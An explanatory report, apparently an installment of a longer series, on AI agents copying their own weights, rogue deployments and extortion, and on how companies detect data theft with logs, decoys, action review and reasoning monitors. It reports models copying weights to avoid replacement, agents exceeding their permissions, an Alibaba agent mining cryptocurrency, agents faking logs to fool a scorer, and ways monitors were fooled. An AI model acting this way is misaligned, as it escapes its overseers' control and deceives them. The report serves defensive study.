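| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

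The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. When refusals are counted, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 15% of its runs. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, so a company could not rely on them.

For several models, setting up the copy was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run it did not refuse, but only 16% of those runs ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6, released three months later, had much less trouble with that step.

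In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not that one would usually succeed. With the larger Qwen model, the success rates for the first, second and third steps were 19%, 9% and 6%, excluding refusals. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three steps.

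The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences, and a stored login that real applications rarely expose. The prompt named the server, and the researchers made sure it had the specialised chips a model needs. Few servers on the open internet have these chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding a vulnerable one is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The break-in is probably less of a problem for the strongest models now, given what both Astra models did to a hardened network in AISI's tests.

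These tests didn't measure whether an agent could get past the controls protecting an AI company's weights, the step that would matter most there. The agents started with permission to read the weights, on a machine that already held them. They didn't need a second person's approval, and nothing limited how much data they could send out. Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a copy that took them 30 to 60 minutes would have taken more than a day.

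### Whether models try

The replication tests measured whether agents could copy themselves, since the researchers had told them what to do. Air and colleagues summarise three of the few other experiments that looked at whether models would try to replicate for reasons of their own.

In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues reported the same year that Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%, so the behaviour depended almost entirely on that setting. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure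 when given control of a group of computers.

Like the blackmail experiments, all three gave the agent a reason to copy itself and an opportunity to do it, so they have the same weakness as evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at copying in its own evaluations during the period when the ability to do it rose quickly.

Anthropic expects that a real attempt would look more like the theft from Hugging Face than like an escape. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the most likely cause would be an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a long, difficult task, and that the model would probably not try to hide it. A model that copied itself for that reason would use the outside copy for its task and would have no demand to make.

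Anthropic has become less confident that it would catch an escape attempt. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it called it "very likely" that a model trying to escape would have to reveal this in its written reasoning, and rated monitoring a moderate safeguard. In April, for the more capable Mythos Preview, it wrote "likely" and rated monitoring weak. The February report also listed a model's poor ability to fund and maintain itself as a weak safeguard. The April list omits this, although Anthropic still thought that running a hidden, self-sufficient operation was near or beyond the model's limits.

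In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In its risk report that month, the company argued that it would catch a self-exfiltration attempt and limit the damage. The blogger thezvi was not persuaded of either claim (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), and notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, three of which led to hacks of real websites, and that the company found out only through a later review.

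That is a fair reason to doubt that the company would notice quickly. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because the runs took place on an outside evaluator's systems rather than on the clusters where Anthropic stores its models. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### METR's findings on unauthorised copies

A model inside a laboratory could escape supervision without moving its weights, by starting extra copies of itself on the laboratory's own computers. METR studied this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

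METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

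METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. So by "motive" METR mostly meant completing the task, as in Anthropic's account.

The finding about shutdown depends on people knowing that there is an agent to shut down. To test this, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, and if the monitors had had access to them, as they do to a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concludes that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, though this is reassuring only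 as long as models have to write down their plans.

The models METR studied date from February and March 2026, and the events of July bear out at least part of its forecast. More than a week after OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board, the company's leaders still did not see its significance. The incident shows that a laboratory can see part of an unauthorised operation and fail to start the active investigation that METR's reassurance depends on. It was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, however, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

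### A threat to publish the weights

If a model, or a person using one, stole a copy of a leading laboratory's weights, the copy would give leverage only if it met the same four conditions as any other stolen data.

Publishing the stolen weights would hurt the developer, which would lose exclusive control of its product. It could also hurt the public, since anyone with enough computers could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief could prove it had the weights by sending the developer a small part of the file to compare with the original. Publishing requires storage and an internet connection but not a computing cluster, so the developer would have little reason to doubt that the thief could do it.

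The last condition, that paying makes publication less likely, is the difficult one, because the developer could never confirm that the thief had deleted every copy. That is a good reason to refuse to pay for most stolen data, but the loss from published weights could be so large that even a slight reduction in the chance of publication would be worth a lot. If publication would cost a developer $1 billion, and paying lowered the chance by one percentage point, paying would be worth up to $10 million by the calculation set out earlier. A criminal gang that held a leading model's weights could therefore have considerable leverage, even with a poor reputation for keeping promises.

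Any leverage an agent gained by copying its own weights would fade quickly, because open-weight models have trailed the best models by less than a year in AISI's tests. A developer that expects open-weight models to catch up soon has less to protect each month it delays.

A threat to publish the weights makes less sense for a misaligned model than for a gang, because anyone who downloaded the weights could retrain them. Air and colleagues point out that further training can strip the safety training from an open-weight model, and it could presumably change the model's other aims as well. A model that threatened to publish itself to preserve its aims would therefore be threatening to let strangers change them. It might still make the threat, as a bluff or because it had not thought this through, but a developer that understood the problem would have reason to doubt it.

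### A copy that survives shutdown

The model could instead tell its developer that shutting it down is pointless because a copy is already running elsewhere. The developer would face embarrassment and legal consequences, and an unsupervised model might harm the public. Anthropic notes that criminals might also steal the weights from wherever the copy was running, which is a danger even if the copy achieves nothing.

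A copy could prove it existed by sending messages from outside after the developer had switched the original off, but staying in existence would be harder. Renting the two high-end chips needed to run the larger Qwen model in the tests by Air and colleagues costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. The most capable models may need specialised systems and far more hardware. A copy would have to keep paying for this hardware or stealing it. Anthropic judged in February that an escaped model faced a substantial risk of shutting down because of technical errors or lack of money, even if nobody was trying to stop it.

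If a model's aim is to avoid being shut down, it has more reason to hide a copy of itself than to bargain with it. A copy running safely elsewhere already achieves that aim, and the developer has nothing further to offer. Making a demand would also give up the copy's main protection, that nobody is looking for it. METR found that agents could not keep a rogue deployment going once a company made shutting it down a high priority, and a message from the copy would raise that priority faster than almost anything else. The developer would find it harder to reach an outside copy than one on its own machines, but cloud companies and the police could help.

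The argument is weaker for a copy that is about to fail because it cannot pay for its computers. Such a copy might have reason to demand money or processing time, and might prefer to extort someone other than its developer, without revealing what it was. The victim would face an ordinary anonymous extortionist, and the threat would not involve the stolen weights. The argument also assumes that the model plans well. METR found the agents of early 2026 much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an adversary's behaviour than at engineering, so one of them could well have made a demand against its own interests.

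A developer might also refuse to bargain because it thinks the threat is small. Anthropic rates the potential for major or irreversible harm from an escaped Mythos Preview as low compared with most other dangers it considered. It adds that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. thezvi calls the corresponding argument in the August report hand-wavy and sees no reason to presume that an escape by the company's newest internal model would not be "quite bad". thezvi seems right to want more evidence, because the models have improved much faster than the published reasoning has. But a company that holds Anthropic's view would be a poor target for extortion, even if that view is wrong.

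### A sale to a rival

Selling the weights would hurt the developer commercially, and the buyer would supply the computers to run the model. The buyer could also easily check that the weights were genuine by running the model and seeing how well it performed. But a secret sale involves no threat. Like the hacking tools that Peter Williams sold to a Russian broker, the weights would be worth more to the buyer if the developer never found out.

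A thief could turn the sale into extortion by asking the developer to outbid the rival. This threat would be less believable than a threat to publish, because the developer could not tell whether a buyer existed. It would also warn the developer of the sale. The developer could then alert the authorities, which would make the purchase much riskier for any company that has to obey the law, though a government or a criminal group might worry less about that risk. If the developer paid, it would again be unable to check whether the thief had also sold the weights.

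Selling the weights would have the same drawback for a misaligned model as publishing them, because the buyer would control the copy and could retrain it. A person with access to the weights has a much more obvious reason to sell them. Neither seller would need to send the developer a demand, so the first sign of the theft would have to come from the developer's own records of who opened the weights and what left its network.

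## Monitoring accounts, files and network traffic

Most companies already record who logs in, which files they open and what leaves the network. They do this to catch intruders and dishonest staff, but the records can also expose an AI agent preparing a theft. At Alibaba, firewall alerts were the first sign that an agent in training was making connections nobody had asked for. Monitoring catches large or clumsy thefts much better than small ones that resemble ordinary work, and it is harder to use when the account belongs to an agent.

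### How companies learn of a breach

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) records who gave the first warning in the intrusions the company investigated in 2025.

| Source of the first warning | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Victims are getting better at detecting breaches themselves, though they found only 43% in 2024. In ransomware cases, they still most often first learn of the breach from the attacker. This could well be even more common when a gang only copies data, because the victim's systems keep working and there are no locked files for staff to notice.

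A company that discovers a theft late may also have lost the evidence. Half of the cases involving North Korean IT workers went unnoticed for 122 days or more, and Mandiant says that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. A company that keeps logs that long and discovers such a worker on day 122 has lost the records of the first month. Those could have been the most important records in the Secureworks case, where the contractor copied his employer's data soon after starting a four-month job. Kutscher advises keeping logs well beyond 90 days, which would also help a victim check an extortionist's claims.

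### Six controls and what each one catches

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by an American non-profit, gives defenders a common vocabulary for data theft. Its Collection category covers gathering material from shared drives, email, code repositories, customer databases and chat, which an office agent also typically reads in its normal work. Its Exfiltration category covers moving that material out of the network.

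Staging is part of Collection. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Staged* (2017) says that preventive controls cannot easily stop it, because it relies on ordinary system features such as copying and compressing files. Defenders therefore have to notice staging as it happens. The table lists the main controls in the order a thief would encounter them, except for decoys, which could come at any point. The last column is a rough judgement because false alarms vary widely between companies.

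| Control | What it records | What normal looks like | Sign of a theft in preparation | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and permission logs | Logins and changes to access rights | Known accounts using the systems their jobs require | An account enters an unfamiliar system or gains new rights | Theft through access the account already has | Moderate, from new projects and job changes |
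| File and database records | Who opened what, and when | Material related to current work | Records with no link to the job | A small theft that resembles the job | High, unless the system knows what the job is |
| Alerts on copying and packing | Files gathered in one place or compressed | Backups, software builds, reports | Sensitive files from several sources collected together | Theft of a few files | High among programmers and administrators |
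| Data-loss prevention | The content of outgoing messages and uploads | Routine correspondence and attachments | Customer records or keys in material about to leave | Content it cannot read or does not recognise | High, because harmless text can look sensitive |
| Outbound limits and alerts | Destinations and amounts of data | Approved services and usual volumes | A test transfer, a new destination or an unusual volume | Small transfers to services the company already uses | Low if few destinations are approved, otherwise high |
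| Decoy credentials and files | Any use of the bait | Nobody touches it | A search for passwords or valuable files reaches the bait | A thief who goes straight to the real data | Very low for credentials, higher for files |

### Logins and file access

Sign-in and permission logs are best at detecting an agent that exceeds its access. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that its agents had done this by taking administrator control of an internal service. The logs are much less effective at detecting theft by someone like Cameron Curry, whose contract allowed him to open the payroll data he stole.

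To catch that kind of theft, a company has to judge whether the person had a reason to open the file. Google has a system that attempts this. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facade* that it has watched for dishonest or compromised employees since 2018. One neural network turns facts about an employee, such as their role, team, projects and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database, using the people who have opened it before. The system then compares the two:

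anomaly score = distance between the employee's numbers and the resource's numbers

Training brings the two lists close together for ordinary work, so a large distance between them means the access is unusual. Google has few real thefts to learn from, so the developers trained the system on ordinary activity and on artificial mismatches made from that activity.

This design is meant to catch the theft of a single valuable document. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that older systems, which look for unusual volume, detect a bulk theft only after it has happened and miss a small one altogether. In tests that mixed simulated attacks with real activity at Google, the system identified attackers with a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, and as low as 0.0003% for single events. It also uncovered several real malicious events within weeks of its introduction.

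Google reported these results for its own system. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping false alarms this low means missing more attacks. They consider this necessary because even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day at a company that logs 10 million events daily.

Most companies' controls are much less effective. Picus, which sells security testing, analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks that its customers ran on their own live systems in the first half of 2026. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that defences blocked 69% of the attacks overall but only 37% of actions by an attacker who had already logged in. The defences blocked quiet searching and data collection about 10% of the time.

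A company can still notice an attack that it fails to block, but the customers' systems logged 58% of the simulated attacks and raised an alert for only 14%. Those averages cover every type of attack, not just data theft, but they suggest that a company will often have a record of a theft that nobody has looked at. The record can help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop the data from leaving.

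### Copying and packing

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Data Staging Prior to Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for sensitive files that are moved into temporary or shared folders and then compressed or copied in batches. None of these events is suspicious by itself, so the alert depends on several happening close together. Each company has to decide which folders, programs and time spans the alert covers.

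Agents have left this kind of trace, including the archive and the outside storage account in the Hugging Face theft. Cisco Talos advises defenders to focus on such behaviour rather than on particular tools, because thieves often use the same programs as honest staff.

Rules that look for bulk copying or compression also produce false alarms, because backup programs copy files in bulk every night and programmers routinely compress folders. When a rule produces too many, an analyst usually adds an exclusion, which tells it to ignore a particular program or account. Each exclusion may be sensible, but they accumulate. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Analysts had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

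Analysts were no quicker to remove an exclusion from a rule that was the collection's only protection against a technique. Dhananjeyan and U offer the plausible explanation that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it later. Their data come from a shared public collection, and a company's private rules could be better or worse maintained.

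Excluding an office agent from alerts because it gathers and packs files all day would turn off those alerts for an account that can reach a great deal of data. Elastic, which sells security software, recommends against trusting everything an approved agent does. It suggests reducing alerts for routine actions, such as installing software, but keeping them for serious outcomes, such as collecting passwords or contacting an unusual destination. This is good advice, but it is more likely to catch an agent that needs to steal passwords than one that already has access to the files.

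### Inspecting what leaves

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing material for anything that should stay inside the organisation. According to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), commercial products combine pattern matching, trained classifiers and analysis in the cloud. Pattern matching finds text with a fixed form, such as a payment-card number. Cloud analysis requires a company to send documents to an outside service to find out whether they are sensitive, which exposes the sensitive ones to that service. The alternative is costly equipment on the company's own premises.

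Patterns also match a lot of harmless text. *Argus* (2025) examined scanners that look for leaked passwords and keys in source code, and found that broad rules frequently flagged test data and filler text. Reviewing these false alarms takes time and increases the risk that a developer overlooks a real leak. For extortion, failing to detect sensitive text matters more. Patterns can detect a spreadsheet of customers' identity numbers but not a lawyer's frank letter about a client, which a law firm might pay far more to keep private.

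Independent laboratories mostly test a different kind of product, which monitors computers for signs of attack. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that eleven security companies took part in MITRE's 2025 evaluations and that several advertised detection rates of 100%. Sophos, one of the eleven, describes a scenario that included data collection and exfiltration. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) covers a 14-step attack and assesses how much noise the products generate, which makes it more useful to a company that needs staff to review alerts.

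Companies' live systems perform far worse. Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*, reports that they prevented only 7% of simulated exfiltration. This figure is not directly comparable with the vendors' 100%, which refers to detecting attacks rather than stopping them. Companies may also choose to let suspicious transfers through because blocking a legitimate one interrupts somebody's work. Picus has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most attempts would succeed. A product's good test results therefore do not show that a company using it can rely on this last check.

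Alerts on outbound traffic require less understanding of the content. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* (2025) recommends looking for sensitive files being read, followed soon afterwards by an unusually large upload to a storage service. It suggests setting a volume threshold, a list of approved services and normal hours for transfers. Detection is difficult, as MITRE ATT&CK notes elsewhere, because a company's computers already communicate with popular web services and its firewall may already allow the traffic.

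Limits on the volume of outgoing data do little to protect small files, as the earlier comparison with model weights showed. Allowing traffic only to a short list of approved destinations helps protect files of any size, but it is practical only where the work needs few destinations.

### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba learned from a firewall that an agent was acting outside its task. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper about training a model called ROME, describes the incident. The model trained in sandboxes, where it practised tasks such as programming and learned from rewards.

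Early one morning, the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an ordinary cause, such as a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The unusual traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the actions that led to the traffic. In the most serious case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could have allowed remote access to the machine. It had also used the company's specialised chips to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained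 no instructions to do either, and the tasks did not require it.

The match between two separate sets of records is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. The cause of the behaviour is less certain. The researchers attribute it to the training process, but their account does not give the number of runs affected, and outsiders would need the logs to test the explanation. The account describes no theft of data. It supports the narrower claim that an agent can open an unauthorised route out of a company's network without being told to, and that ordinary network monitoring can detect it.

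Detection was easier in this setting because training servers have a limited range of legitimate traffic, so mining and probing stand out. Suspicious traffic would be harder to spot from a sales assistant, which contacts new outside addresses every day. The paper also describes a sandbox system that restricts each sandbox's network access. If those restrictions were already in force, the firewall detected traffic that they had allowed, which is a good argument for using both.

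The firewall data did not show who was responsible, so the team needed the agent's own records to rule out an outside intruder. A company that logs network traffic but not its agents' actions might have spent weeks looking for a hacker.

### Decoys

A decoy credential is a fake password or key with no legitimate use, so any attempt to log in with it is suspicious. Opening a decoy file is suspicious for the same reason. Decoys can reveal an attempted theft before any data leaves, and they don't require judging what activity is normal.

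Decoys should work well for catching agents that search widely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials from many places and tried them, so a fake credential planted among the real ones might have exposed the agents sooner. Sysdig's detailed record of the JadePuffer attacks probably came from a decoy server. Researchers are also designing defences against AI attackers. *PocketAgents* (2026), a paper on automated defence, cites one such project, *Cloak, honey, trap* (2025), by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky.

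A decoy file's chance of catching a thief depends mainly on how much the thief copies. If the thief picks files at random, then approximately:

chance of touching a decoy = 1 − (1 − share of files copied)^(number of decoys)

Suppose a company hides 20 decoy files among 10,000 files. A thief who copies a tenth of the files at random has about an 88% chance of copying at least one decoy (1 − 0.9^20), while one who copies ten files has about a 2% chance. Real thieves do not choose at random, so detection also depends on where the decoys are placed and how plausible they look, and a success rate measured at one company would be a poor guide to another.

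Decoy files are less reliable when honest agents are at work, because an agent asked to summarise a folder will open everything in it, including a fake payroll file that a person would have no reason to open. Decoy credentials have less of this problem, because an honest agent might read a fake password by accident but is unlikely to log in with it. A company with many office agents should prefer fake credentials to fake documents, or at least raise the alarm only when a decoy document moves somewhere it should not.

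### When the account belongs to an agent

Opening many files is among the easiest signs of a human thief to measure, but it is much weaker evidence of theft by an agent. An agent might open 5,000 contracts in an hour because its user asked which ones expire next year, while a person who did so would almost certainly be doing something unusual.

Activity outside working hours is also a weaker sign of theft when a company uses agents. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* describes agents that run around the clock with almost no human involvement. If a company schedules long tasks for its agents, an alarm for transfers at three in the morning would go off every night until somebody added an exclusion.

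The logs may also record the agent's actions under its user's name. DTEX lists some signs that a program is responsible, including activity when nobody appears to be at the computer, sudden bursts with no obvious trigger, and network traffic with a repetitive rhythm. These signs can help distinguish an agent from its user, but they don't show whether the agent is stealing data, because agents doing legitimate work produce them too.

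Detectors designed to monitor people may need more than new settings to monitor AI agents. Google's detector treats its subjects as human identities and judges them partly by their meetings and teams, which an agent does not have. It also discards unusual events when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, since they probably share a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe because they assume that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That is reasonable for employees but doubtful for copies of one model, as the mass attack on Hugging Face showed.

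Companies can regain much of their ability to monitor activity by changing how they set up their agents. The first step is to give each agent its own account, linked to the employee responsible for it. Investigators can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and the company can suspend the agent without locking the employee out. The company still has to keep a record of the agent's instructions. DTEX recommends monitoring these alongside the agent's behaviour to establish intent and to notice when the behaviour departs from the instructions.

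Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do and make it easier to monitor. If an agent that answers support requests can open only customer records, an attempt to open the payroll is an obvious anomaly, and the system can refuse it. An agent with access to everything could open the payroll without violating its permissions.

Mandiant advises companies to establish what normal behaviour looks like for their AI tools. For agents, it is probably most useful to set this baseline by type of task rather than by account, because an agent, unlike most employees, has a written statement of what it should be doing at that moment. A monitoring system can compare the files an agent opens with those that earlier agents needed for the same kind of task. Like any check of access against purpose, this will help least with open-ended requests. A dishonest employee could also write an instruction that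 makes the theft look like a legitimate task.

Finally, a company can restrict agents to approved destinations. The list should name specific accounts, not just services, because North Korean workers copied their employers' code to personal accounts on sites that programmers use every day. Even a company's own site may be unsafe if the public can read it, as the archive on Hugging Face's public page showed.

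### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector can be accurate and still be nearly useless when thefts are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is a theft. Its detector catches 95% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions:

false alarms per day = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

thefts caught per day = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding one theft takes about 21 eight-hour shifts. After hundreds of false alarms, analysts may also dismiss the real one.

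Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% came from rules that had correctly matched the activity they were written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Better pattern matching would not have removed those alerts, because only someone who knew the reason could dismiss them.

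Now suppose the company adds a second detector of the same quality and investigates only the sessions that both flag. If the two are independent:

false alarms per day = 99,999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10

thefts caught per day = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

The second check cuts false alarms by 99% and still leaves a 90% chance of catching the theft. Ten alarms a day is manageable, and is also the limit Google's team set for daily investigations. But if the company suffers one theft a year instead of one a day, its analysts will review about 3,650 false alarms that year, with a 90% chance that the theft is among the sessions they check.

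Independence is the doubtful assumption. Two detectors are independent if a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Honest work that looks strange to one detector will often look strange to the other too. An agent that moves a department's files to a new system will open unusual records, copy them in bulk and send a lot of data over the network, all for a good reason. The number of false alarms then depends on the overlap:

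false alarms from both = false alarms from the first × share that the second also flags

If the detectors are independent, the second flags 1% of the sessions that the first wrongly flagged, and the company gets ten false alarms a day. At 30%, it would get 300 a day.

Detectors can also fail together. Two that read the same log will both miss thefts if the log stops arriving, and Picus attributed 41% of the failures in its customers' detection rules to problems with log collection. Investigating a session when either detector flags it, rather than only when both do, would catch 99.75% of thefts if their misses were independent, but would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. If both miss the same thefts, the company still catches only 95%. That 95% is an average over the thefts the company used for testing, and a careful thief may be harder to catch.

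A company can make its checks more independent by basing them on different evidence. A file-access alert and a decoy credential are a better pair than two alerts on bulk copying, because a legitimate file migration would set off both copying alerts but would not involve the decoy credential. File records and decoys still cover only the agent's actions. A monitor that reads the agent's instructions and written reasoning may also be able to detect that a user requested the migration.

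## Monitoring the agent itself and stopping it in time

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record of a theft than an employee would. A company can keep the agent's instructions, every action it takes and, with many models, the reasoning it writes. Software that reads these records may catch a theft while the agent is still planning it. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have given more than a day's warning in July. But a warning helps only if someone stops the agent before it sends the data, and sending a small file can take seconds.

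### The records that only an agent produces

An agent's instructions are the user's request plus any standing rules the company has written. A tool call is the agent's request to do something, such as open a file or send an email. A complete log includes both the call and its result. Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is the text in which a model works out what to do next.

Suppose an agent has emailed a folder of customer contracts to an unknown address. The mail server would record the same message whatever the cause. CyberScoop warned that without the agent's instructions, investigators may be unable to tell the possible causes apart. With all three records, they can compare four explanations.

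| Explanation | Instructions | Tool calls and results | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The user asked for something similar | Wrong file or wrong address | The agent seems to think it is doing the task |
| Dishonest user | The user asked for this transfer | They match the request | The agent treats the transfer as its task |
| Hijacked agent | Nothing about a transfer | A page or email the agent read asked for it | The agent may refer to the planted request |
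| Misaligned agent | Nothing about a transfer | Nothing the agent read asked for it | The agent may state an aim of its own |

Investigators can conclude that an agent was misaligned only by ruling out other explanations, so gaps in the log are dangerous. If the company stored the address of the web page used to hijack an agent but not its text, and the attacker has since changed the page, the agent will look misaligned. The company can respond to a hijacking by restricting what the agent reads, but a misaligned model is a reason to withdraw every agent that runs on it.

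Reasoning is the best of the three records for judging motive. Wijk and colleagues used it to correct Hugging Face's account of what the July intruders mainly wanted. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), and AISI reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal. A written plan to steal is therefore a very good reason to stop an agent, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

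The agent must not be able to alter the logs its monitors read. In July, agents tried to erase or fake parts of their records to fool the scorer, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed those logs.

Old logs are also worth keeping. The Beijing News reported that OpenAI had found about two dozen cases of misbehaviour by mid-September, that the number was rising as it reviewed its records, and that it would need months to finish. But the logs may contain customer data and passwords, so they need as much protection as the files the agent opened. Hugging Face said one benefit of using its own computers to analyse the attack was that none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company.

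### Reviewing a risky action before it runs

Companies can use these records in three main ways, which differ in how early they act.

| Control | What triggers it | Who is told | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action review | An action that needs extra permission | The user, if the reviewing model wants confirmation | The action, before it runs |
| Human approval | An attempt to send data outside | The user or another approver | The transfer, until someone agrees |
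| Reasoning monitor | Signs of misconduct in reasoning or actions | Safety, security and research staff | Nothing at first, then the whole run |

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode called auto-review, which holds any action that needs more than the agent's usual permissions and passes it to a second model. If that model classifies the action as risky, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the action. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the mode by default, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

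A review that starts only when an agent needs extra permission can miss data theft. An AI sales assistant that is already allowed to email anyone would not need extra permission to email a customer list, so the review might never start. A company that wants protection against theft has to make sending data outside the company trigger a review too.

Review by a second model works best against attacks that require many dangerous steps. Suppose the second model catches 80% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent. An attack with five dangerous steps would get through about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2^5), while a theft with only one would get through one time in five. Real misses are not independent, because a model that misses one dangerous action will often miss similar ones.

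### Asking a person before data leaves

Approval can be as simple as leaving the last step to the user. One of DTEX's test jobs ended with an unsent email, so nothing would have left the company until a person pressed "send". In a stricter version, the software holds every upload and outgoing message, shows a person the content and destination, and releases it only if that person approves.

If an agent needs its user's approval before sending data, the user can spot an unexpected recipient and catch a mistake, a hijacking or a misaligned agent. But a user who ordered the theft will approve it, so stopping that theft requires a different approver, such as the person responsible for the data. Anthropic similarly requires a second employee to authorise access to its model weights.

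The approver should also see the file itself, because the agent's summary may be as misleading as the harmless-sounding description of malicious code in the July attack.

Approving every message takes a lot of time. A company with 500 agents that each send 20 messages a day would have 10,000 messages to approve daily. At 30 seconds each, that is about 83 hours of work a day. People who approve hundreds of messages in a row will also soon stop reading them. If the rule covered only attachments to new addresses, and these made up 2% of messages, the work would fall to under two hours a day, but stolen data sent to a familiar address would go through without approval.

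### How a reasoning monitor raises the alarm

A reasoning monitor follows the whole run, so it can detect a plan that no single action would reveal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something worrying, they pass the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the sequence of events. The investigators look for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

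By October the system had four automated layers followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Running the least demanding detectors first saves computing power, but OpenAI still estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored. An ordinary company would probably have to rely on its supplier for the first layer, because it cannot inspect the internal workings of a model that runs on someone else's servers.

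OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the run.

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue despite an alert. Under the new rule, a run with an unresolved alert of the most serious kind should stop, even if staff are unsure whether there is a problem. This will interrupt some legitimate work, but that is reasonable when the alternative is an irreversible theft.

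### What OpenAI's tests on the July case are worth

OpenAI already had a reasoning monitor in July, but it concentrated on coding agents used by staff and on major training runs. The company later compared its newer safeguards with what had happened. Besides the more than hundredfold reduction in attacks with its commercial setup, mentioned earlier, it reported two results:

- The current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
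- Action review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

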